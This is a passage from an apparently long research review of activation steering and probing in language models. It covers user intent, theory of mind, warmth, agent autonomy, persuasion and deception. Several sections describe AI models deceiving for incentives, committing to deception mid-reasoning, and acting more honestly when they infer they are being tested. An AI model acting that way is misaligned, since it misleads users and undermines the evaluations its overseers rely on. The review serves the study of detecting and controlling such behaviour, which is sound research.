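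| Study | What the signal distinguishes | How readable it was | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Errors on questions the model usually gets right, from other errors | 71.6% accuracy; always guessing the commoner kind gives 66.7% | Accuracy changed by −0.2 points in the main test |
| Roy and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers from right ones | AUC 0.58 to 0.73 across seven models | 0% of wrong answers corrected at six strengths |
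| Galeone and colleagues | Invented things from real ones | AUC 1.000 | The difference of means made invented answers more common |
| Walsh and Barkett | Settled outcomes from paper ones | Clear separation on new prompts | Median bet and risk rating unchanged |

Probes can decode the first two signals only weakly. Liu's probe found just 34% of its target errors. In the study by Roy and colleagues, the five largest models' confidence in their own answers was a better detector than the probe. Poor steering along such directions is not very surprising, and we can infer little from it about an intent that a probe can read almost perfectly.

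The 0% correction rate in the trivia study is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues added a difference of means at one token position and one layer, without correcting any of well over 2,000 wrong answers. Even an irrelevant disturbance often corrects a few answers when the model's top choices are nearly tied. In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a random direction corrected 6% to 9% of errors on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt. A rate of zero suggests that the intervention either hardly affected the answers or garbled them. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a direction with no causal role from a badly set intervention.

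Liu's negative result is more convincing. He tried 29 combinations of layer, strength and kind of direction, and the same code successfully steered refusal. The interventions changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions he examined closely. Removing the error direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had no such effect. About 88% of the direction overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu suggests that the error signal shares directions with the calculations that produce correct answers, so pushing along it disturbs both. A small trained network, which could edit each hidden state differently, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

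A simpler explanation is that the right answer changes between questions, from B on one to D on another, and a single fixed vector cannot supply a different answer each time. Ravulapalli and Chadha avoided this problem by using a probe to set the target. Their prompts paired several entities with tasks, added distracting words, and then asked for one entity's task. When the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's. On the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this repaired 67% of the errors, compared with 8% for a push of the same length in a wrong direction. Accuracy on all the prompts in a test set rose from 32% to 75%.

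Intent is more like this case than like Liu's. Someone who wants recognition for a birdhouse needs much the same kind of reply as someone who wants it for a poem, so one vector might serve for both. Failures to correct factual errors are therefore not enough reason to expect that steering by intent will fail.

The share of errors that the repairs fixed also rose during pretraining, from 2% to 67% on Pythia-1.4B and from 16% to 51% on Pythia-6.9B. The later layers may have come to respond more strongly, or the probe may have chosen better targets. When Ravulapalli and Chadha supplied the correct target, they could repair 239 of 298 errors on the smaller model by step 8,000 of 143,000, while the probe's targets repaired only 56. At the end of pretraining, the correct targets repaired 241 of 271 errors and the probe's targets repaired 174. The smaller model's later layers were therefore responsive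 early on, and most of the gain after that probably came from better targets. On the larger model, the share of errors repaired with the correct target rose from 46% to 87% over the same period, so more responsive later layers probably contributed to the gain there.

The betting study comes closest to showing that a model can represent information without using it for a particular decision. The average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way Walsh and Barkett steered. When they asked the model directly whether the outcome was settled, the share of "settled" answers rose from 14% to 20% when they steered one way and fell to 12% when they steered the other. So the representation may have slightly influenced the model's judgement about the outcome without influencing the bet. But the second test used a slightly different steering direction, and some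 of its prompts repeated the instruction by accident. Walsh and Barkett also steered the bets at only one layer, so another layer might have worked.

### Why a small cosine proves little

The angle between a direction that detects an intent and one that controls it may not be enough to diagnose these failures. Galeone and colleagues built both directions from the model's output weights. Their detection direction favoured cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and their control direction favoured words typical of refusal. The cosine between them was 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for two unrelated directions in a space of the same size. Three other models gave similar values.

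Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine predicts steerability and concluded that it does not. Their counterexample was the same model's habit of putting JSON, a common data format, inside code fences, the markers that set off computer code. One direction in the output weights both detected the fences and, when added at sufficient strength, removed them from every reply. Yet a difference of means for the same habit was nearly perpendicular to that direction. Two directions that each detected invented entities almost perfectly also had a cosine of only 0.11. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular detectors of the same property, so the angle between one of them and a control direction is weak evidence of whether the property can be steered.

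Control did not fail completely, since adding the vocabulary-based detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. Galeone and colleagues also rotated this direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a new set of questions with subtle inventions, refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated vector, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. However, they did not test the unrotated vector on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, rotation added only one refusal, so it may account for little of the improvement.

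A study of values shows another way to misread a cosine. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a question involved each of four values that come up in discussions of climate change, such as social justice and concern for future generations. They also built a difference-of-means vector for each value by comparing the model's hidden states with and without an instruction to speak for it. The cosines between the probe directions and these vectors were only 0.01 to 0.09, and the paper describes the probe directions as causally inert.

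The steering results contradict that description. Another language model judged whether steered replies emphasised each value more than unsteered ones. The score was how often they did so for the intended value, minus the average for the other three. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe directions scored 5.8 points and the difference-of-means vectors scored 5.9. The difference-of-means vectors reached 14.0 only after a correction for the overlap between the four vectors.

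The probes also tracked what a question was about, while the other vectors tracked what the reply emphasised, so there is little reason to expect the two kinds of direction to align. With intent, too, a direction for senders who want criticism may be nearly perpendicular to a direction for critical replies, as Kwon found, and either might still steer the model.

### Directions that reach the output

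A more direct approach is to measure how much a direction moves the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, do this with the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when an entry of the hidden state changes slightly. If v is a steering vector, Jv lists the resulting changes in the scores of all the possible next tokens. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For a small push, the total probability of the concept's tokens then changes by approximately

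σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here σ is a standard deviation and Corr a correlation, both weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the push changes the output in any direction. The second, responsiveness, is how much the concept can vary in the given context. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the right tokens.

If the concept's tokens have total probability P, responsiveness is σ(r) = √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same capacity and alignment would have one-fiftieth of the effect. Steering therefore mostly promotes what the model was already somewhat likely to write. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the most likely 2.5% of tokens.

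Shafran and Geva tested the three factors with 50 concepts on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. In the typical case, the output was sensitive to an effective 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. On most of the models, the best directions for one concept in two contexts had an average cosine below 0.2, so any fixed vector is a compromise between contexts.

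Ordinary probe weights had less capacity than differences of means. To fix this, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, averaged over their examples and the next few tokens. They then trained a probe as usual, but projected its weights onto the span of those directions after each step. This causal probe, as they call it, classified 90.4% of examples correctly, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, was higher by a median of 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma.

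This is good evidence that much of what helps a probe classify is useless for steering, and that an experimenter can remove it without losing much. The practical gain is smaller than it looks from the percentages, because causal probes often steered only about as well as a difference of means, which is much easier to compute. Causal probes make the most sense when an experimenter wants one direction for both reading and steering.

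Applying the method to intent would require a list of tokens that express it. "Congratulations" is a fair sign of recognition, but unsolicited advice can begin with almost any word. It would help that Shafran and Geva's formula can add up effects over several later tokens, but someone would still have to decide which tokens count as advice.

Other researchers have averaged Jacobians over many contexts to find directions that consistently affect later output. According to the J-space findings of July 2026, a model can report and flexibly use some of its representations but not others. If a sender's wish for recognition were among the others, a probe could read it even though the model could neither describe it nor apply it to an unfamiliar situation. An easy first check is to ask the model what the sender wants. A correct answer would show that the model can report the intent, but the model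 might infer the answer from the message's words instead of using the representation that the probe reads.

### Wrong direction, wrong layer or unused information

The choice of layer looks like the main problem for Kwon's contrast between recognition and criticism, since the same kind of vector apparently failed at layer 24 and worked a few layers later. But the effect of the layer is hard to separate from the effect of the vector's direction. A vector added to the residual stream at layer 24 is still there at layer 28 unless the layers in between cancel it. The layer-24 probe may have produced a direction to which later layers don't respond. An experimenter could check this by taking the vector that works at layer 28 and adding it at layer 24 with the same length. If it worked there, the original direction would have been at fault.

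The strict form of the third explanation is false for this contrast, because Qwen2.5-3B's unsteered replies already varied a great deal depending on what the sender wanted. But the model may use a different copy of that information from the one the probe reads at the last token. While writing its reply, the model can attend directly to the opening of the message, where the sender's wishes are clearest, so the copy at the last token could have little or no influence.

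The contrast between implied wishes for support and for practical help is harder to explain. Probes could detect it, but the unsteered replies hardly depended on it, and steering with the learned vector worked no better than steering with random ones. A better direction or layer might work, but the results are also consistent with the models making little use of this information.

### An experiment to tell them apart

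An experimenter can distinguish the three explanations by transplanting whole hidden states. Galeone and colleagues copied the hidden states at layers 20 to 25 from a run that produced clean JSON into a run that would have produced code fences, and the fences disappeared in all ten attempts. This method doesn't require choosing a direction, because it copies everything the model stored at those layers.

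For intent, the experimenter would run two birdhouse messages with the same ending, one from a sender who wants recognition and one from a sender who wants criticism. At each layer in turn, they would copy the hidden states of the shared ending from the first run into the second and let the model write its reply. If the copied states affect the reply, the model should offer feedback less often, moving towards its rate for recognition messages. At each layer, the experimenter would also add a difference of means, probe weights and a causal probe, along with random directions matched for KL divergence.

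If the transplant changes the replies at a layer where the vectors fail, the vectors point the wrong way. If it changes them only at other layers, the vectors were applied at the wrong layer. If it changes them at no layer, the model makes no detectable use of the copy in the ending. The opening would still contain the request for criticism, though, which could hide a real effect of the transplant. The experimenter should repeat the test while blocking attention to the opening from both the ending and the reply, so that the transplant is the model's only source of information about what the sender wants.

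A transplant can reproduce only the difference that the messages already make. Steering raised how often the model honoured recognition above the unsteered rate, which a transplant could not do. For implied wishes the natural difference is small, so the experiment would need several hundred messages to detect even a complete transfer.

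## Steering beliefs, stances, strategies and deceptive purposes in conversation

Kwon steered a model's representation of what its user wants. Most related work steers something else, such as what a character in a story believes, how friendly the model's own replies are, or whether those replies mislead. Several of these experiments produced large changes in social behaviour, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The meaning of these changes depends heavily on how they were measured, because counting cheerful words and checking for false statements give very different evidence about a reply's purpose.

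### What other people believe and want

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The classic test uses a story about a false belief. In one such story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor sees the swap, she believes the pitcher holds almond milk. If she doesn't, she still believes it holds oat milk. A model that always answers with the true contents gets the first version right and the second wrong.

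Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used these stories to test whether models represent a character's belief separately from the truth. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in two models with seven billion parameters each. In Mistral-7B, many heads tracked what was true, but only a small group in the middle layers tracked what the character believed, with accuracy above 80%.

They then steered the most accurate heads while the model answered questions. Steering along the direction for "the character believes this" changed almost nothing. A direction for false statements that the character believes worked much better. It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, but lowered it on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%.

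A model could score perfectly on the false-belief stories by always assuming that the character missed the change, so the fairest measure is the share of scenarios in which it gets both versions right. Steering raised this share from 31% to 58% on Mistral, compared with 32% for random directions. On DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, and random directions gave 40%. Steering therefore made Mistral better at following the character's point of view, but on DeepSeek it mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

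Belief is one of the three states in the belief-desire-intention model that Andreas used. Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, tried to alter all three in Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters. They used LatentQA, which changes a model until a decoder that reads its hidden states gives a chosen answer. They worked with negotiations in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a picnic.

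For each test, Jafari and colleagues took a line that a human negotiator had written and gave two copies of a model the dialogue leading up to it. They altered one copy to represent the belief, desire or intention behind the line and left the other unaltered. Three other language models then judged which copy's response was closer to the negotiator's line. They chose the altered copy's response 67% of the time for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, where 50% would mean no improvement. The altered copy did worst on the intentions to show empathy and to describe a need, perhaps because the unaltered models already expressed these well.

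These win rates are hard to interpret because the altered copy received information about the line it was supposed to write and the unaltered copy did not. A fairer comparison would have used an unaltered copy whose prompt stated the intention in words. The intention was also that of the negotiator whose next line the model was writing, so the result concerns control over the purpose of the model's own text and provides little evidence about steering by what the other person wants.

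In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) begin with a failure like the one in the birdhouse replies. A model correctly infers that the other negotiator wants firewood but then offers water. To find where the model represents such information, they inserted the hidden states from one layer into a second copy of the model and asked that copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended. For both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the answers were generally most accurate when the hidden states came from the first few layers. On Llama, accuracy for one negotiator's desires fell from 41% at layer 2 to 2% at layer 24.

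Li and colleagues call this causal tracing and conclude that information about mental states sits mainly in the early layers. It would be surprising for a model to finish such an inference that early, and there is a simpler explanation. The hidden states of the first layers are still close to the words themselves, so the second copy could have read the dialogue from them and inferred the answer itself. It may have failed on later states because it had never received input in that form. Jafari and colleagues, who trained their decoder to read hidden states, got their best results on a Llama 3 model of the same size from layer 15, not layer 5, so the best layer evidently depends on which model reads the hidden states.

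Li and colleagues changed the replies without a fixed vector, by training small matrices in the early layers until the second copy answered the questions about mental states correctly. The second copy then wrote the next line of the negotiation from the altered hidden states. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges rated the mental-state reasoning in Llama's lines at 0.165 before the change and 0.485 after it. Training more layers on the same data gave a rating of 0.310.

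The advantage over that broader training was much smaller for negotiating strategy, at 0.595 against 0.560. The choice of judge also made a large difference. Qwen's score for mental-state reasoning rose from 0.017 to 0.751 when a language model judged it, but from 0.140 to 0.565 when people did. Even on the human ratings, targeting the model's representations of the negotiators clearly changed how far its replies took their wishes into account.

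### Warmth, distance and support

Experimenters can more easily steer the purpose of the model's own reply, because they can write examples of the desired manner. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make a chatbot character behave like a distant crush (guarded, occasionally warm, and inconsistent) by steering a single neuron of Qwen3.5-4B.

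A neuron in this sense is a unit inside a layer, not an entry of the hidden state. Each one adds its own fixed vector w to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. Chawla and Dhiman raised the activity by

Δa = d · m / ‖w‖,

where m is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. The residual stream then changes by Δa · w, which has length |d| · m, so d is a relative strength like Kwon's. Steering with one neuron is therefore ordinary steering with a ready-made vector, and the examples only serve to choose which of the model's roughly 295,000 neurons to use.

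The examples were eight messages, each with a guarded and an eager reply. When asked about meeting again soon, the guarded character says maybe next week and the eager one suggests tomorrow. Chawla and Dhiman tried several candidate neurons and chose one in layer 9. Three language models rated the character's distance from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 without steering, 2.58 to 2.96 with the chosen neuron at a strength of 0.3, and 1.17 to 2.00 with three random neurons.

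In a further test, they switched between +0.3 and −0.3 during a conversation to make the character alternate between warmth and coldness. The three raters, again language models, judged that the character moved in the planned direction in 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 planned switches. For a random neuron on the same schedule, the counts were 7, 9 and 8.

The effect seems real, but it works mostly in one direction. Steering the neuron made the character distant on the cool turns, but replies on the warm turns scored about the same as unsteered replies, so switching back only restored its usual friendliness. The agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, since two of them gave identical scores to 256 of 324 replies. When a person compared steered and control replies blind, many pairs seemed equally distant.

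The neuron may control the character's general willingness to engage rather than interpersonal distance specifically, since a character unwilling to engage with anything would also seem distant. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character sometimes replied "Who cares about math". At a strength of 0.3, it gave the answer in one of three trials, compared with eight of nine for the random neurons. With so few trials, this is only a hint. Without the character prompt, steering hardly affected how well the model carried out ordinary tasks.

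Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B toward emotional support. They subtracted the average hidden state of neutral texts from that of emotionally expressive ones, and added the difference at layer 2 over the last 15 tokens of a text-message conversation. They chose the layer by testing which parts of the model most affected the next word in sentences such as one about floods destroying villages, where "devastating" fits.

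The steered replies had a more positive sentiment and contained more first-person pronouns and more keywords related to listening. The average score for words of joy rose from 0.125 to 0.135, and the score for positive words rose from 0.230 to 0.249. These differences were statistically significant, but the changes in joy and positive words are small. All of the measures concern vocabulary, so none of them shows that a reply responded to the other person's trouble. More frequent use of "I" may even mean that the model talked about itself instead. The experiment is good evidence for a change in tone, but Niranjan and colleagues describe the change as an increase in emotional support.

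### Asking the user or acting

A model with access to tools also has to decide whether to ask the user a question or continue the task. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of such a model separately: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token.

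Yap trained a probe for each trait on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream:

v = Σ w_j d_j.

Here w_j is the probe's weight on feature j and d_j is that feature's direction. This combines many features into one vector, so there is no need to find a single feature that matches the trait. Yap then ran the model on 50 tasks with and without steering. The model could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user.

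Without steering, the model asked the user 1.04 times per task and used other tools 0.30 times. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, it asked 0.12 times and used other tools 2.10 times. At strength 5, it stopped using tools altogether. The other four vectors also made the model ask less, although they were meant to change other traits. Yap concluded that the five traits share one dominant axis, which runs from deferring to the user to acting independently. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.09, but most of them belonged to different layers, which makes them hard to compare.

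Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Yap counted a task as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing received full marks for autonomy. The vectors for persistence and risk had the largest effects on this score, and they mostly made the model ask fewer questions without making it act instead. The examples for deference were about following instructions literally and not challenging the user, but Yap measured deference by whether the model asked questions. Someone who does as they are told asks fewer questions, so it isn't surprising that the deference vector lowered the deference score.

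The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors all increased the use of other tools, so a shared tendency to act is plausible. But they led to different actions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. Yap tested no random directions, and because the model asked by default, any strong push away from its usual behaviour might have reduced the number of questions.

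The autonomy vector worked when Yap applied it only to the prompt, but had no detectable effect when he applied it only during generation. Yap infers that the choice between asking and acting is made while this model processes the prompt, and he links this to the model's unusual architecture, in which most layers carry information forward in a running memory. This explanation is untested because there was no ordinary transformer for comparison. Kwon's vector did work during generation, so both timings are worth trying when steering a new model.

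### Persuading without being asked

Steering towards persuasion has been less successful. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering Qwen2.5-7B towards other traits would make it start trying to persuade people. They used vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and built another for persuasion itself from 36 pairs of examples with and without an attempt to persuade.

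The test covered 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitements to serious crime. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and an automatic evaluator judged whether the model argued for it. The prompt did not tell the model to persuade anyone. The test measured only attempts to persuade, not whether a real user would have changed their mind.

Chang and colleagues first added each vector at a single layer. Then they steered at all layers, using at each layer ℓ the difference

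v_ℓ − v_(ℓ−1).

Because added vectors persist in the residual stream, these differences add up to roughly the vector that belongs to the current layer.

Neither approach reliably increased persuasion. The steered models took on the intended personas, but they attempted persuasion about as often as the unsteered models, and slightly less often in several categories. In the single-layer tests, the hallucinating persona raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. The persuasion vector gave similar results, although it was derived from the behaviour that the test measured. A larger set of examples or a different steering strength might have worked better.

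Fine-tuning showed that the model could change. After Chang and colleagues fine-tuned it on stereotypically evil replies, its attempts to persuade rose from 23% to 70% for conspiracy theories and from 0% to 82% for the most harmful claims. Fine-tuning on honest arguments about harmless topics raised attempts for conspiracy theories to 59%. The unsteered model already argued for harmless factual claims 91% of the time. This also shows how broad the measure is, since telling a doubter that a true claim is true counts as persuasion even if the purpose is only to inform.

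### Deceiving with and without an instruction

Researchers can easily collect examples of deception by telling a model to lie, but a model that misleads users in practice would usually do so without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether directions learned from one kind of deception work for the other. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out the relevant truth).

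He computed differences of means for both situations and added them at layers 19 to 32. Another language model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Type of deception | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only, steered towards honesty | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Incentive only, steered towards deception | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
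| | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to deceive, steered towards honesty | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Told to be honest, steered towards deception | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Directions from instructed deception reduced spontaneous deception almost as much as directions from spontaneous examples did, or more. Directions from spontaneous deception worked less well on instructed deception, although an explicit instruction to lie is probably harder to override than an incentive.

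Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also separately analyzed the scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated. Steering with the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The percentages suggest there were only about 29 such scenarios. Roughly a third of the fabrications were apparently so easy to disrupt that almost any steering would remove them, but the learned directions removed far more.

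The usable range of steering strengths was narrow. These results come from a strength of 1.0, and at higher strengths the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text and its replies lost coherence. The omission scores also need some caution. Luikham checked the judge by hand and found that it sometimes penalised replies for leaving out details the user hadn't needed, so a vector that merely made replies shorter could raise the omission score. The fabrication scores are stronger evidence, because the prompt contained the truth and a false reply contradicted it.

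The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. Yet a probe at that token predicted which prompts would lead to spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The usual problem is the opposite, that an intent can be read but not steered. One possible reason for Luikham's result is that each difference of means was scaled to a standard length, so even an average difference too small to classify single prompts became a full-length steering vector.

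The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were also almost perpendicular at the last token of the prompt, at least at the one layer for which Luikham gives the cosine. Quite different directions led to similar behaviour, as in Yap's experiment.

### Where a model commits to deceiving

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may change course as it does so. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, located these changes in four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If 10 of the 50 continuations end in deception after one sentence and 35 after the next, the probability of deception has jumped from 0.2 to 0.7. They call a jump of more than 0.3 a commitment juncture.

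The models played five roles in which deception is advantageous, such as a car seller who knows about hidden defects or a job candidate who could invent a better offer. No prompt told them to deceive. Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive reasoning traces contained a juncture, which came on average 57% to 67% of the way through. Human readers could usually see the change too. A majority of them predicted deception in 26% of cases when they read up to the sentence before a juncture, and in 79% when they also read the juncture sentence.

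Many traces had no sharp turning point, so the tendency to deceive may have built up gradually or been present from the start. For GPT-OSS-20B, only 16% of deceptive traces had a sudden turn towards deception, while 71% of honest ones had a sudden turn towards honesty. In these scenarios, the model seems to have been more likely to deceive until something in its reasoning changed that. The figures apply only to scenarios in which the model had both deceived and been honest, because Merrill and Srivastava excluded all others.

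They also report that intervening on fewer than 10% of a model's attention heads at these sentences made deceptive commitment less likely, including in roles they hadn't used to choose the heads. This suggests a steering vector might need to act only around the juncture, which would disturb the rest of the text less than steering every token, as Luikham does. An experimenter would first need a way to detect the juncture as it happens.

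Their labels are mechanical, which avoids disagreements between judges but can count errors as deception. In one role, a guide who earns money for each instruction directs someone through a maze, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A small model that is bad at mazes would make such moves even with no tendency to mislead. The label is more convincing for the job candidate, who has to claim an offer that doesn't exist.

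### When the purpose of a message is to test the model

All these scenarios are artificial, and a model may represent them that way. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. It is an inference about the sender's intent. For example, the model may infer that someone sent a message about a used car to find out whether it will lie. If a model is honest only when it infers that it is being tested, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

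An experimenter could use steering to check whether a model deceives less when it takes a message to be a test. They could build a direction by contrasting obvious test messages with matched messages from ordinary use, subtract it while the model works through a scenario, and see whether deception becomes more common. Repeating this with random directions matched for KL divergence would show how much of any increase came from disturbing the activations alone. It would also help to ask the steered model what the message is for, and to check that its answers to harmless questions stay the same.

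### Which purposes responded

The table shows one main result from each steering or training experiment. The scales differ, so the sizes of the changes can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What the researchers tried to change | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tracking a character's belief, Mistral-7B | Both story versions right | 31% | 58% | 32% |
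| Jafari and colleagues | A negotiator's mental state, Llama 3 (8B) | Closer to the person's own line | 37% | 63% | – |
| Li and colleagues | Use of negotiators' mental states, Llama-3-8B | Human rating, 0 to 1 | 0.165 | 0.485 | – |
| Chawla and Dhiman | Interpersonal distance, Qwen3.5-4B | One model's rating, 1 to 5 | 1.17 | 2.92 | 1.50–1.83 |
| Niranjan and colleagues | Emotional support, Llama-3.1-8B | Words of joy | 0.125 | 0.135 | – |
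| Yap | Autonomy, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | Tool uses per task, other than asking | 0.30 | 2.10 | – |
| Chang and colleagues | Unprompted persuasion, Qwen2.5-7B | Attempts on conspiracy theories, hallucinating persona | 24% | 28% | – |
| Luikham | Spontaneous fabrication, Llama-3.1-70B | Fabrications turned honest | – | 97% | 35% |

The evidence is strongest for steering belief tracking on Mistral, interpersonal distance and fabrication, because in each case the learned intervention had a clearly larger effect than random interventions. Steering changed autonomy a great deal, but there is no comparison with random interventions. Steering hardly changed persuasion. None of these experiments steered what the sender of a message wants from the reply, so the most direct evidence on that is still Kwon's contrast between recognition and criticism, along with the related work by Cheng and colleagues.

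The experiments on support and distance both measured the manner of replies, which is a poor substitute for their purpose because the same purpose can require opposite tones. Someone whose exam went well and someone whose father has died may both want support, but cheerful words suit only the first. A vector that controls support should make replies more joyful in the first conversation and less joyful in the second, whereas one that controls only tone would make both more joyful.

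## Testing whether steering worked

A large enough vector will nearly always change what a model writes, so a changed reply is weak evidence that the vector controls an intent. The experimenter has to define success before generating any replies, then show that steered replies meet that standard more often than unsteered replies, replies prompted by a plain instruction, and replies steered with an irrelevant vector. Four benchmarks and one audit published since January 2025 have made such tests stricter. None tests steering by a sender's intent, but most of their methods would apply to it.

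### The procedure in order

1. Define the behaviour that would show the model had acted on the intent. For recognition, the rule might be that a reply acknowledges what the person made and offers no advice. The rule also has to settle borderline cases such as praise followed by tips, which made a large difference to Kwon's scores.
2. Choose the layer, tokens and strength on development messages, then leave them alone. Luo and colleagues also recorded a digital fingerprint of every direction before anyone looked at the test results, so that nobody could swap in a better one afterwards.
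3. Generate open-ended replies at the length and with the settings that users would get. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, applied no penalty for repeated words, although many steering studies do, because users don't normally apply one. A penalty can also hide the repetition that strong steering causes.
4. Score the replies without telling the rater which ones came from steering.
5. Compare the scores with those of the unsteered model, the same model with an instruction that states the intent, and the same model with random and shuffled-label directions. The instruction deserves as much care as the vector.
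6. Report how much of the result could be chance. If the experimenter generates several replies to each message, they should resample whole messages, because replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together.

Small tests are especially bad at showing that steering did no harm. Suppose 77% of 60 people who ask for criticism get it, both with and without steering. If the two sets of replies are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +15 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a serious loss. Comparing the steered and unsteered replies to each message usually narrows the interval, but a few hundred messages would be safer.

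### What each measure misses

The easiest measure to run is the probability the model gives to each of two prepared answers. It needs no judge and picks up small changes, but these may be too small to affect which answer the model chooses. Luo and colleagues built a direction against sycophancy and tested it on 1,024 new factual claims. On Qwen3-14B, steering shifted the model's preference towards the correct answers but did not detectably change how often it chose them.

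The model might also write neither of the prepared answers. In another test, Luo and colleagues wrote prompts about 64 facts in which the user was either right or wrong, then compared scores for complete answer choices with human ratings of free replies. On Qwen3-14B, the choice scores improved as intended. But in free replies to users who were wrong, the model stated the correct fact only 1.6 percentage points more often than without steering, with a 99% lower bound of −9 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed the test on choice scores, but its free replies to the same users stated the correct fact 17 points more often, with a 99% lower bound of 5 points. So the choice scores were a poor guide to free replies on both models.

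A word list is transparent and always gives the same result, but it detects only the expressions on it. It can miss "Have you thought about a bigger roof?", which gives advice without the usual words, and could mistake the praise in "I wouldn't change a thing" for advice because it contains "change". A classifier based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, handles unfamiliar wording better but can miss advice in a warm reply, as Kwon's second classifier did.

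A language model judge can apply a more detailed rule, but it may ignore part of it. When Wu and colleagues asked for one overall rating, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. They got more stable ratings by asking about the concept, the instruction and fluency separately, and by requiring an explanation before each score.

Even a carefully prompted judge should be checked against human ratings. Luo and colleagues fixed their judge, a Gemma model, in advance and required a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 against three human raters. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The judge reached 0.562 and scored 0 on at least one of the main categories, so they did not use its ratings as confirmation. The check should include steered replies, because a judge that does well on ordinary text may do badly on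 the odd text steering can produce.

Human raters have limits too. The three raters agreed almost perfectly, but their task was easy. They mainly had to decide whether a reply stated a fact, and all but one of the 1,368 replies were coherent. Whether a reply gives someone the recognition they wanted is much more open to dispute, and raters have to guess what the sender wanted. The senders would be the best judges. They could share something they had really made, record what they hoped to get from the reply, and then rate several replies without knowing which were steered. No published test of steering by intent appears to have done this.

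### AxBench and its combined score

AxBench was the first large comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning on open-ended replies. Wu and colleagues used two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. A typical concept is references to rental services and their equipment. For each concept, they built the steering methods from 72 examples that expressed it and 72 that didn't.

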